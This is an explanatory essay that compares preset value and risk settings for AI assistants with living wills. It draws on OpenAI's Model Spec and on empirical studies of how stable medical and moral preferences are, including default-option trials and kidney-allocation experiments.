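# Should users preset the value settings their AI assistants act on?

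## What a value setting is and what it shares with a living will

AI assistants now book travel, buy goods and send messages for their users, and they make choices along the way that nobody spelled out. Some of these choices depend on facts the assistant can look up, but others depend on what the user values, such as whether tact is worth a small lie or how much money is reasonable to risk for a better price. The user can settle such questions with a preset setting, which is a value, rule or level of risk fixed before the decisions it will govern. The alternative is ongoing elicitation, in which the assistant learns what the user wants during use by asking, observing the user's choices or inviting correction.

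Patients have used something close to presets for decades. In an advance directive, people state while competent how they want doctors to treat them once they can no longer decide. Researchers have asked patients again later to see whether their wishes had changed, and have tested how well other people carry those wishes out. The evidence on AI assistants is much more recent.

Suppose a user asks her assistant to book a business trip to London, buy a present for her host there, and write to a colleague to get her out of a dinner. A moral setting would probably change the message most. The assistant would write that she would rather have the evening free if honesty were set high, but might invent another engagement if it were set low. A moral setting might also rule out a present from a seller with a bad labour record, or favour a more expensive flight with lower emissions.

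A risk setting would change the choice of flight for a different reason. Suppose one flight costs $500 but has a tight connection, with a one-in-ten chance that she misses it and pays another $900, while a direct flight costs $620. The connecting flight costs $500 + 0.1 × $900 = $590 on average, so an assistant that weighs outcomes only by their probability buys it. But people differ in their risk attitude, the weight they give to bad outcomes relative to good ones. If she weights the possible loss by w (1 for someone indifferent to risk), the connecting flight counts as 500 + 90w, and the direct flight is the better choice when w is above about 1.33. A user who ticks "somewhat cautious" has probably never considered whether she means 1.2 or 1.5, but the assistant would buy the connecting flight at 1.2 and the direct flight at 1.5.

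### Kinds of preset, and the option of asking

The simplest preset is a specific instruction, such as "no connections under two hours", which settles only the cases it names. A general value statement, such as "I care about the climate and I hate being late", applies to far more decisions, but somebody has to work out what it implies for each one, including those where the two concerns conflict. A strength dial sets how much one value counts relative to the others. The weight w is one such dial, and some researchers have built dials into the written principles, or constitutions, that govern a model's behaviour.

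A standing limit forbids or caps a kind of action without ranking the actions it still permits. A budget of $4,000 for the London trip rules out business class, but it doesn't help the assistant choose between the $500 flight and the $620 one.

OpenAI uses nearly the same trip as an example in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant draws up a "scope of autonomy" before it books anything. The scope covers which goals the assistant may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost, and requires a timer after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. For London, the assistant proposes two standing limits, a $4,000 budget and 24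 hours to finish, says it will assume she prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether to go ahead. It must ask again before stepping outside the scope, even when doing so looks good for the user.

A one-off request is not a preset. According to the summary in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the newest edition of the Spec requires the model not to store such a request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. The Spec also separates what the user said from what the model inferred, and an inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. Economists draw a related distinction between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. If our traveller ticks "cautious" but chooses tight connections whenever she books for herself, her stated and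 revealed preferences conflict, and under OpenAI's rule the assistant follows the setting she ticked.

The people who build an assistant decide how often it consults its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* orders designs by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant leaves planning and execution to the agent but gives feedback and preferences along the way. The essay treats the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action. Presets matter more as the user moves towards observing, because the agent has fewer chances to find out what she wants.

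But OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything. An agent can also ask only in some cases. KIberblick describes an example from the new edition in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

### What the developer lets the user set

The user is not free to set everything. OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives as a reason that models need good judgement where their instructions are silent. The backbone of the document is older. It is the chain of command, a ranking of instructions by source, which OpenAI set out in the 2025 edition as follows, from highest to lowest:

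- Root: rules in the Spec itself, which nobody can override in a conversation.
- System: rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by type of user, for instance by age.
- Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
- User: instructions from the person using it, plus defaults that give way only to an explicit instruction.
- Guideline: defaults that also give way to context.

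A higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and at the same level a later instruction overrides an earlier one. Text that the assistant finds on a web page has no authority of its own.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes root and system rules as hard rules, which neither users nor developers can change. They are mostly prohibitions, aimed at catastrophic risk, physical harm, lawbreaking and the like. The rest are overridable defaults, the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Tone is a guideline, which users can override implicitly, so a user who asks for a pirate's voice has permitted some swearing. Objectivity is a user-level default, so a user who wants the assistant to argue from one side has to say so explicitly. OpenAI's reason is that a shift in factual stance should be visible rather than inferred from hints.

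Developers sit between the two. In one of the Spec's examples, the developer for a shop called Acme has told the assistant to steer customers towards Acme's own products. A user's preset to "always find the lowest price anywhere" would presumably have no effect there, even though no hard rule would be involved.

The October 2026 edition mostly keeps this arrangement. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two texts line by line and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with one exception that matters for risk settings. The principle that the assistant should keep side effects small, and above all avoid irreversible ones, has moved from root to user level, so on paper a user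 can now tell the assistant to take less care. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an assessment generated by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that users could in effect do this before.

All of this describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully match. The company also argues that somebody must set a model's values, however clever models become. Its reasoning is that intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics because mathematics has right answers, but intelligence does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values on which people disagree. That seems right, but it leaves open whether whoever sets the values should do so in advance.

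### Advance directives and substituted judgement

American law has two main types of advance directive, according to Pope (2025) in *Advance Directives*. A living will gives instructions about treatment, and a durable power of attorney for health care names a person to decide. Pope adds that people often combine the two, and that a living will can also record core values and goals of care, which may help at least as much as specific treatment wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* has an example of each kind of statement: "Do not prolong my life if I enter persistent vegetative state" is a conditional instruction, while "I am a fighter" describes what sort of person the patient is.

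These line up fairly well with specific instructions and general value statements. The hard rule also has a counterpart, since a living will cannot compel doctors to give care that is medically or ethically unwarranted. The named proxy is harder to match, but the nearest equivalent is the assistant itself, which has to apply old wishes to new facts. Pope sees the ability to respond to present circumstances as the proxy's great advantage, and prefers that any written instructions guide the proxy rather than bind. He is less enthusiastic about living wills that people complete long before they fall ill, partly because many people's preferences change with their circumstances.

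A surrogate is the person, chosen by the patient or by law, who decides for a patient who cannot. Surrogates should apply substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen in the circumstances if she were able to, rather than what they would want in her place. On the orthodox legal view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the surrogate follows a substantive directive if there is one. Without one, the surrogate reconstructs the patient's choice from her past decisions and values. If too little is known for that, the surrogate falls back on the patient's best interests, which in practice has often meant what a reasonable person would want.

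An assistant that follows the Model Spec goes through a similar series of steps. It obeys an instruction that fits the case. If there is none, it interprets what it knows of the user's intent. If it knows little, under the 2025 edition it assumes the goals and preferences of "an average, reasonable human being".

### Where the analogy is weak

The resemblance does not extend to how predictions are used. A surrogate has to treat the best guess at the patient's choice as the choice itself, because nobody can ask the patient. Under the new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's models may raise considerations and help a user reflect, but they should not treat the decision they predict she will make as one she has already made.

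An AI assistant can usually ask its user what they want. By contrast, in most American states an advance directive takes effect only after the patient has lost the capacity to decide, and until then the patient's own word prevails. The alternative to a living will is therefore guessing what the patient would want, while the alternative to an AI preset is usually asking the user. Suppose a living will and a preset each lead to the choice the person would have made in 70% of cases, and relatives without a document would make that choice in 60%. That is a good argument for the living will but a poor one for letting an assistant spend money without checking.

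The user also sees results. She finds out whether she made her connection, and she can change the setting before the next trip. A patient whose directive has come into force can rarely learn from it or revise it. The user also decides often, mostly about familiar things, while someone filling in a living will has to imagine conditions she has never been in. Settings for travel and shopping may well be more stable than wishes about life support, but that is a guess until somebody measures it. Frequent decisions also make constant asking burdensome, which counts in favour of presets.

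A living will mostly concerns the patient's own body, and the case for obeying it rests on her right to govern her own care. A moral setting also affects third parties, such as the colleague who receives the invented excuse and never agreed to the setting. The 2025 Spec tells the assistant to prefer actions that disturb non-users as little as possible, but the user's autonomy is still a weaker reason to follow a moral setting than the patient's autonomy is to follow a living will.

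None of these differences is absolute. If a flight is cancelled at three in the morning and the last replacement seat is about to sell while the user is asleep, the assistant is briefly in much the same position as a surrogate deciding for a patient. The medical evidence applies more directly to assistants that work unattended than to those that stop to ask.

### Three questions and two measures

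Whether a preset does its job depends on three things, in a hospital as much as on a laptop:

1. Does the preference stay the same between the day the person records it and the day someone acts on it?
2. Does the agent or surrogate read it correctly?
3. Does it guide well in situations the person did not imagine?

A preset can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. The traveller may be just as cautious in June as she was in January, but the assistant may take "cautious" to mean 1.5 when she would have said 1.2. Or the assistant may understand her preferences about connections exactly, but nothing she ticked covers what to do when a strike closes the London airports and the choice is between cancelling on her host and flying to Paris in the hope of a seat on the train.

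The most common measure is the match rate, the share of decisions in which the agent's or surrogate's choice equals the person's own. This rate can fall because the person's preferences have changed, even if the agent or surrogate follows her recorded answers correctly. If the traveller would now answer a fifth of the items on her old form differently, an assistant that copies the form perfectly will match only 80% of her present choices.

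Match rates also flatter anyone who guesses the popular answer. If a patient would accept nine treatments in ten, a surrogate who says yes to everything scores 90% without knowing anything about the patient. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, takes out the agreement that the two parties' overall rates of yes and no would produce by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

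Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the surrogate who always says yes, expected agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Two assistants can each match their users in 80 purchases out of 100 and still have different kappas. If the first assistant and its user each say yes half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the second assistant and its user each say yes 80% of the time, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. So there is much less evidence that the second assistant knows its user. Neither the match rate nor kappa accounts for the stakes, since both count an unwanted aisle seat the same as a message the user would never have sent.

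## Patients asked again: how stable living-will choices are

To find out whether a recorded wish still holds when someone acts on it, researchers ask the same patients the same questions again weeks or years later. The most recent review of this work, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), weakens the case for living wills. It covers 25 studies of 5,711 patients, selected from 4,508 titles and abstracts. Eleven studies dealt with advanced cancer, four with heart failure and two with kidney failure, and the rest mixed several illnesses. Some asked about treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation, some about where the patient wanted to die, and others about goals of care, meaning the broad aims of treatment, such as living longer or having less pain.

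In ten of the 25 studies (40%), at least half the patients changed their answer at least once. The proportion was the same among the studies that the reviewers rated as good (six of 15). Of the study features the reviewers examined, only the number of assessments was clearly associated with more change. Each extra assessment was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answer (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), while the length of follow-up made no visible difference. The reviewers call this regression exploratory, and it has only 15 data points and considers one factor at a time.

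In these studies, the changes were linked mainly to patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis. Cancer patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Patients who felt hopeless tended to shift towards preferring quality of life over length of life. Heart-failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. Age and gender made no difference in any study that tested them. But each of these findings comes from only a few studies, sometimes just one, and two studies of patients with poor well-being had conflicting results.

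### Why more asking finds more change

The share of patients who have "changed at least once" can only go up as researchers keep asking. Suppose every patient has a 20% chance of changing in each interval between interviews, whatever happened before. After n interviews, the share who have changed at least once is

1 − 0.8^(n − 1)

Two interviews find 20% and seven find about 74%, although nobody has become any more changeable.

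That share also includes patients who changed their minds and then changed back. If there are only two options, say comfort care and life extension, the same assumptions give the share whose latest answer differs from their first. This second share is more relevant to living wills, because a patient who wavers and returns to her first choice has a living will that still matches her wishes. The last column of the table is based instead on the assumption that a quarter of patients are waverers with an 80% chance of changing each time and the rest never change.

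| Interviews | Changed at least once (everyone 20% per interval) | Latest answer differs from first (everyone 20% per interval) | Changed at least once (a quarter waver, the rest never change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| 4 | 49% | 39% | 25% |
| 7 | 74% | 48% | 25% |

So two interviews are not enough to show whether everyone's choices drift or only a minority of people waver. The difference matters a lot for anyone relying on a form, because if only a minority waver, it might be possible to identify them and ask them more often.

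The real data look more like general drift, at least over short periods. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) asked 104 patients with a life expectancy of six months or less whether they preferred life-prolonging or comfort care. After one month, 19% had changed their preference. The team followed 74 patients for a second month and 44 for a third, and by the end 33 patients, or 32%, had changed at least once. If every patient had the same 19% chance of changing each month, the expected number would be about 37, which is fairly close to 33. With so few patients, though, the results would also fit a mixture of people who waver and people who are steadier.

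The closest real counterpart to the seven-interview row is a Singapore study, *Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients*. Malhotra, Hu and colleagues (2020) interviewed patients every four months for up to two years, or up to seven times each. Among the 200 patients interviewed at least twice, 64% switched between preferring aggressive and non-aggressive care at least once. Under the simple model, that result requires at least a 16% chance of switching per interval, and more if many patients missed interviews. Patients switched in both directions, so some presumably returned to their original preference.

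Murali and colleagues also used the highest proportion when a study reported several, which raises their figures. A study in which 15% of patients changed their minds about ventilation and 40% about feeding tubes would count as 40%. A few of the studies erred in the other direction by counting patients who dropped out as stable. The net effect is hard to judge, but "at least half changed" does not mean that at least half of all living wills are wrong.

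### The earlier evidence of stability

Ten years earlier, the evidence seemed much more reassuring. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) covered 59 articles, 24 of which had enough data to calculate how many patients or preferences had stayed the same. In 17 of those 24, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Decisions to refuse a treatment were more stable than decisions to receive one, and patients who had already done some advance care planning had more stable preferences than those who had not.

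The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Murali and colleagues found ten studies in which at least half the patients changed, but in the other 15 most did not. They also point out that the older reviews drew on studies with only two assessments a short time apart, and the arithmetic implies high stability under those conditions. In addition, some of the older figures are percentages of preferences, while others are percentages of people. If a form has five questions and each answer independently has a 90% chance of staying the same, then 90% of the answers are stable, but 41% of the patients change at least one. Auriemma and colleagues thought the methods too varied to combine the results into one estimate. Citations of their review tend to omit this caution. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, for example, cites the review for the claim that about 30% of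 patients make unpredictable changes, which is a much simpler result than the review reported.

One disagreement is over how serious illness affects stability. In the 2014 review, seriously ill patients generally had more stable preferences than older people without a serious illness, and nine studies that tracked changes in health found no consistent link with changes in preference. Murali and colleagues studied only seriously ill patients, found considerable instability, and attributed it partly to health.

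The highest stability figures come from the Netherlands. In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (2018), van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues followed people who already had an advance directive. They sent questionnaires every 18 months from 2005 to 2011 to 4,463 members of a right-to-die association and 1,263 members of a Christian patients' association. Among those who had experienced a life event, such as a change in their own health or a death in the family, 96.8% to 98.1% reported that their views had stayed the same or grown stronger.

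But the researchers asked people whether the event had changed their preferences, rather than putting the original choices to them again and comparing the answers. Someone whose views have drifted may honestly believe that she always held her present ones. Other figures from the same cohort give some reason to doubt these self-reports. In each 18-month period, between 6% and 10% of the right-to-die members with a life event altered their directive or wrote a new one, while only about 3% said that their views had changed or that they were in doubt. Some of the alterations may have been routine, such as naming a new proxy. The people in the cohort were also unusually committed, since only 7% of the Dutch population had a directive at all and most of the cohort had joined an association that campaigns on the subject.

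Other evidence suggests that people are poor judges of their own consistency. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) combined questionnaires with long interviews. Some participants expected their preferences to stay the same but changed their questionnaire answers, while others expected their preferences to change but gave consistent answers. So the Dutch result is decent evidence that people committed to their directives rarely notice a change in their preferences, but much weaker evidence that they would fill in the form the same way again.

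### Whether goals last longer than treatment choices

A natural response is to record general goals instead of specific choices. A patient may change her mind about feeding tubes but still value her independence, just as a traveller may change her mind about an airline but still hate being late. If goals outlast specific choices, a value statement should be a better preset than a list of instructions.

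Etkind and colleagues ran a similar test with frail older people in south London who had recently been acutely ill. At the start, 82 people with a median age of 84 rated six goals from 0 to 4, and the team repeated the questions after 12 and 24 weeks. Ratings for quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital were each stable in 80% to 86% of participants. Ratings for the sixth goal, extending life, were stable in only 61%, and they changed in both directions.

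The researchers used a lenient measure for these figures, counting a rating as stable if it moved by no more than one point. Most people rated the first five goals 3 or 4, and someone who began at 4 counted as having changed only if she fell to 2 or lower. Etkind and colleagues concede that most people would probably always call comfort important.

The team also asked which goal mattered most, and these answers were much less stable. Of the participants who answered at least twice, 82% changed their top choice at least once. Many found it hard to choose between several things they cared about, so a small shift was enough to put a different goal first. Other changes were larger. One woman lowered her rating for independence from 4 to 2 after realising that she could not cope alone. A man who had put great weight on supporting those close to him put less on it after his wife died.

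When goals conflict, a decision-maker needs to know how the person ranks them. A doctor learns little from knowing that a patient values both comfort and staying out of hospital if the pain can only be treated in hospital. An assistant has the same problem when it books travel for a user who cares about the climate and hates being late. The user may hold both values for years but change from month to month which one should decide a booking.

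Murali and colleagues found goals no steadier than treatment preferences. But they did not include the type of preference in their regression, so the finding rests on comparing studies that also differ in illness, timing and number of interviews. There is little other evidence. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, counted 48 preference measurements in 39 studies of older people. Of these, 26 concerned treatments and only four general goals of care.

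Even if a person's overall goal never changed, it might not predict their treatment choices. A policy brief from Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, describes interviews with 26 people caring for a relative with severe dementia. About 20 of them gave "no life extension" as their overall goal, yet 80% of those 20 still wanted intravenous antibiotics for a life-threatening infection, 60% wanted tube feeding and 45% wanted resuscitation. Some of these answers may be consistent with the goal, since antibiotics can also relieve discomfort, but resuscitation is harder to reconcile with it. The sample was very small and consisted of carers, not patients, but a surrogate who reasoned from the stated goal alone would often have chosen something these carers did not want.

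### Projection bias

It may seem odd that a patient's wishes about a distant, hypothetical state should depend on how she feels this week. One explanation is projection bias, the tendency to exaggerate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually get the direction of a change right but underestimate its size. In their model, u(c, s) is the value of an experience c to someone in state s, where the state can be hunger, health or what she has become used to. Someone who is now in state s′ and tries to predict how she will value c in state s arrives at

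predicted value = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

If α is 0, she predicts her future tastes correctly, and if α is 1, she assumes they will not change at all. For values in between, her prediction is a blend of her present and future tastes.

The clearest illustration is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. Some were hungry when they chose, and others had just eaten. Of the hungry workers choosing for a hungry time, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of the full workers choosing for a time when they would be full. If those two figures reflect their true tastes, 78% of the full workers choosing for a hungry afternoon should also have picked an unhealthy snack, but only 56% did. Their lack of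 hunger when choosing left them 22 points short, a bit over 40% of the 52-point gap between the two states. Hungry workers choosing for after lunch made the opposite mistake, with 42% picking an unhealthy snack when only 26% should have.

Familiarity evidently does not remove the bias, since everyone has been hungry in the afternoon. That counts a little against the hope that presets for travel and shopping are safe because users have experience with those choices. Still, the distortion should be worse for states a person has never been in. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people who were not patients predicted that life on chronic dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Another team found that the gap widened when the scale was made more precise, which counts against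 the explanation that patients simply use the scale differently. Asking people to think about how they would adapt brought their predictions closer to what patients report.

*Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video* reports that participants' treatment choices for a future with dementia depended on whether they had watched short clips showing that people with the condition can still have some quality of life.

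Projection bias can produce steady answers as well as unsteady ones. A healthy woman who overestimates the misery of dialysis might refuse it on seven forms in a row and be wrong about her future self each time. Once she is ill and her condition fluctuates, the same bias would make her answers fluctuate too. People who are still fairly well, like much of the Dutch cohort, can therefore give highly stable answers and still be badly mistaken about what they will want. It is less clear how much of the instability among the seriously ill comes from projection bias, since the 2014 review found no consistent link between health and changes of preference. A patient who gives up on aggressive treatment after learning that her cancer is incurable may just be responding sensibly to the news.

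Murali and colleagues conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, rather than try to settle the decisions in advance. Researchers have separately tested whether moral judgements are any steadier than wishes about treatment, using choices about who should get a kidney.

### The pre-ticked box

Two randomised trials in the United States cast doubt on the assumption, made so far, that the patient had a preference on the day she signed and that the only problem was keeping up with later changes to it. In the first, reported in *Default Options In Advance Directives*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave legally valid directives to 132 outpatients with incurable lung disease or cancers of the chest. All the forms offered the same options, but one version had comfort care already ticked, another had life extension ticked, and a third had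 nothing ticked. Patients could cross out the marked option and initial another.

Among the 94 patients in the main analysis, 77% chose comfort care when it was pre-ticked, 61% when nothing was, and 43% when life extension was. The pattern was the same for specific treatments. On the same three forms, 54%, 45% and 26% of patients refused a feeding tube, and 42%, 32% and 20% refused resuscitation.

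Patients got their forms at random, so the gap between 77% and 43% roughly shows how many patients' choices depended on the form. If nobody reacts against a pre-ticked box, about a third of these patients would have chosen comfort care on one form but not the other, and the remaining two-thirds would have given the same answer on either. Halpern and colleagues infer that many seriously ill patients "lack deep-seated preferences" about end-of-life care, which seems right for that third but overstated for the others.

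An investigator then telephoned the patients, explained how the team had used the defaults, read their choices back to them and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Of 95 patients, two reconsidered, and neither changed a treatment choice. Satisfaction was equally high in all three groups. The researchers take this to mean that patients were content to be guided. Patients may instead have kept their choices out of inertia, since a new form needed signatures from two witnesses or a notary. Either way, telling patients about the defaults did not reveal preferences that the form had suppressed.

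The larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (Halpern, Small and colleagues, 2020), repeated the result with 515 seriously ill patients randomised at 20 clinics. Of those who returned a valid form, 63.5% chose comfort care when it was the default, 49.5% on the standard form and 37.5% when life extension was the default. Only about half the patients returned a form, but the order of the three groups was the same when the researchers counted everyone. The defaults changed what patients chose but not how long they spent in hospital, their quality of life or where they died. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar effect among Chinese cancer patients, who were much less inclined to choose comfort care to begin with. In that study, 32.6% chose it when it was pre-ticked and 16.3% when it was not.

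A form can influence choices even when every box starts empty. Halpern and colleagues note that people tend to choose the first option in a list more often, and that Five Wishes, a widely used American form, lists life support first in all three of its scenarios. In *Ethics of default options for advance directives*, Halpern suggests that planning should consider patients' goals and values more fully instead of concentrating on specific treatments. That may well be an improvement, but the largest effects in both trials were on choices about the overall goal of care, so a form that asks about values is open to the same influence.

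This means that if a developer sets an assistant's risk dial to "somewhat cautious" by default, many users will leave it there, and the developer can't infer that they are somewhat cautious. A pop-up asking them to confirm the setting probably wouldn't help much, given that patients who had just heard exactly how a form had steered them still didn't change their answers.

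## The kidney allocation experiments: how stable moral judgements are

A patient filling in a living will has to guess how an illness will feel. Someone setting an assistant's moral rules doesn't, because she is judging how to treat other people and can have the relevant facts in front of her. Moral judgements might therefore be steadier than wishes about treatment. Researchers at Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities have tested the stability of moral judgements by asking people repeatedly who should get a donated kidney.

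Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed members of the public pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which should have priority for the only available kidney. Participants completed up to five online sessions of 60 pairs each. Eight features described each patient: dependent children, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, weekly hours of work after the transplant, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, weight, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Of the 1,410 participants, the team analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions, only 132 of whom completed all five.

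Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that people would not recognise the pairs. In two of the six, one patient was better on seven features and the other on only one. In two more, four features favoured each patient. The last two pairs were also balanced but had fewer trade-offs. In one of these, Patient A was obese and childless but had no convictions and did not drink, while Patient B had a normal weight and three dependent children but had two convictions and a daily drink.

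For each repeated pair, the patient whom a person chose more often is her dominant answer, and

response stability = times she gave her dominant answer / times she saw the pair

Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. Average instability in the study ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs. It was lowest for the two lopsided pairs and clearly higher for the four with balanced trade-offs.

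An instability of 20% is more than half of what pure chance would produce. A person who tossed a coin every time would usually have a majority answer, and over six showings that answer would make up 66% of her choices on average. Her instability would therefore be about 34%, not 50%.

### Close calls

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gives good reasons to doubt that people's answers change because they click carelessly in online surveys. In this earlier, smaller work, people judged similar pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The team analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, people gave their own most frequent answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs about which nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. The abstract reports instability of 10% to 18% on controversial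 pairs, but the highest average for any individual pair is 14%.

A pop-up in that study asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed their minds less than 2% of the time, so slips of the mouse explain very little of the inconsistency in their answers. Haste doesn't explain much either, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual one.

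People changed their answers most often when, by their own standards, the two patients were nearly tied. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score both patients. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the gap between the scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger sample, and also found that people who considered more features gave less stable answers.

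This is fairly reassuring for moral presets in clear cases. A user who would never want her assistant to buy from a firm that uses forced labour will probably say so every time. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that near-ties reveal the most about where a person draws the line. A developer who wants to learn a user's values from examples therefore has to rely on the user's least dependable answers.

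Some of the wavering may just be indifference. If the traveller has no preference between a slightly cheaper present and one from a slightly better employer, an assistant that always buys the cheaper one does her no harm, even though its choice will often differ from hers. Boerstler and colleagues object that the kidney patients are not indifferent, even if the person choosing between them is. That seems right, but it is also partly a reason to use a preset, since a fixed rule at least treats people in the same position alike.

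### What a one-time setting would cost

Suppose an assistant asks a moral question once, stores the answer and applies it from then on. Suppose also that the user's dominant answer never changes, but that each time she answers there is a probability q that she departs from it, independently of the other times. The stored answer and a later answer then disagree if exactly one of them is a departure. Either the stored answer departs and the later one does not, with probability q(1 − q), or the reverse happens, with probability (1 − q)q. Together,

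probability of disagreement = 2q(1 − q)

The stored setting disagrees with the user about 11% of the time at q = 0.06 and 32% at q = 0.20. This is nearly twice her own rate of instability, because she may have had an off day when the assistant recorded her answer or may be having one when it checks.

The assistant could do better by asking the user several times and storing the majority answer. If that answer is wrong with probability e and a later answer is wrong with probability q, the two disagree with probability e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q.

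| Chance of departing from the dominant answer (q) | One stored answer | Majority of three | Majority of five | Dominant answer known for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 32% | 26% | 23% | 20% |

No setting can reduce disagreement below q, because the remaining disagreement comes from the user's later answers. That remainder may not count as error, either. If the user departs from her considered view one time in five, an assistant that keeps to that view arguably serves her better than one that copies her lapses.

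These figures are rough, for two reasons. First, people differ a lot in how stable their answers are, which lowers the average disagreement. On each controversial pair in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. If half of all users never change their answer and the other half have q = 0.40, average instability is still 20%, but average disagreement is 24% rather than 32%. Second, the studies work out a person's dominant answer from the same few responses that they then compare with it, which makes people look steadier than they are, as the coin-tosser illustrates.

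The most important assumption is that the user's dominant answer never changes. If she changes her mind for good, the stored answer is wrong every time from then on, and asking her five times at the start doesn't help.

### Whether the rule behind the answers changed

Keswani and colleagues looked for changes of that kind using all 60 answers from each session. They fitted a logistic model for each person and session, which gives each feature a weight and predicts the choice from the weighted total. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the same person's choices on 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is essentially the kappa between the two sets of predictions. It was lower when more time had passed between the sessions, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the gap in time accounts for little more than 1% of the variation.

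The models fitted to a person's choices can differ between sessions even if the person's values haven't changed, because sixty choices don't fix the weights exactly. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a perfectly consistent decision-maker and fitted models to its answers on the pairs their participants had seen. In the larger study, the simulated person's models agreed with each other on about 89% of all possible pairs, compared with 80% for models of a real person's sessions. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models would have appeared even if the person had been perfectly consistent. Random lapses would account for some of the rest, because a person who applies a fixed rule carelessly also produces slightly different weights each time. The decline in agreement over time is better evidence of real change, since random lapses should reduce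 agreement equally however far apart the sessions are, but that decline was small.

Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, so on this measure people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with strangers. Boerstler and colleagues find this surprising. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because they compared strangers using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared a person with herself using models fitted to single sessions, which contain far less data.

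Models predicted choices less accurately for participants whose judgements were less stable. Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants at the median on both kinds of stability. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants in the unstable half on both than for the 147 in the stable half on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that the team had trained on everyone's answers together. Keswani and colleagues summarise this as an increase of 5–16%, but the two figures come from different methods, and the GPT-2 model predicted everyone's choices less accurately than the personal networks did. Some of the gap is unavoidable because no model can predict random departures.

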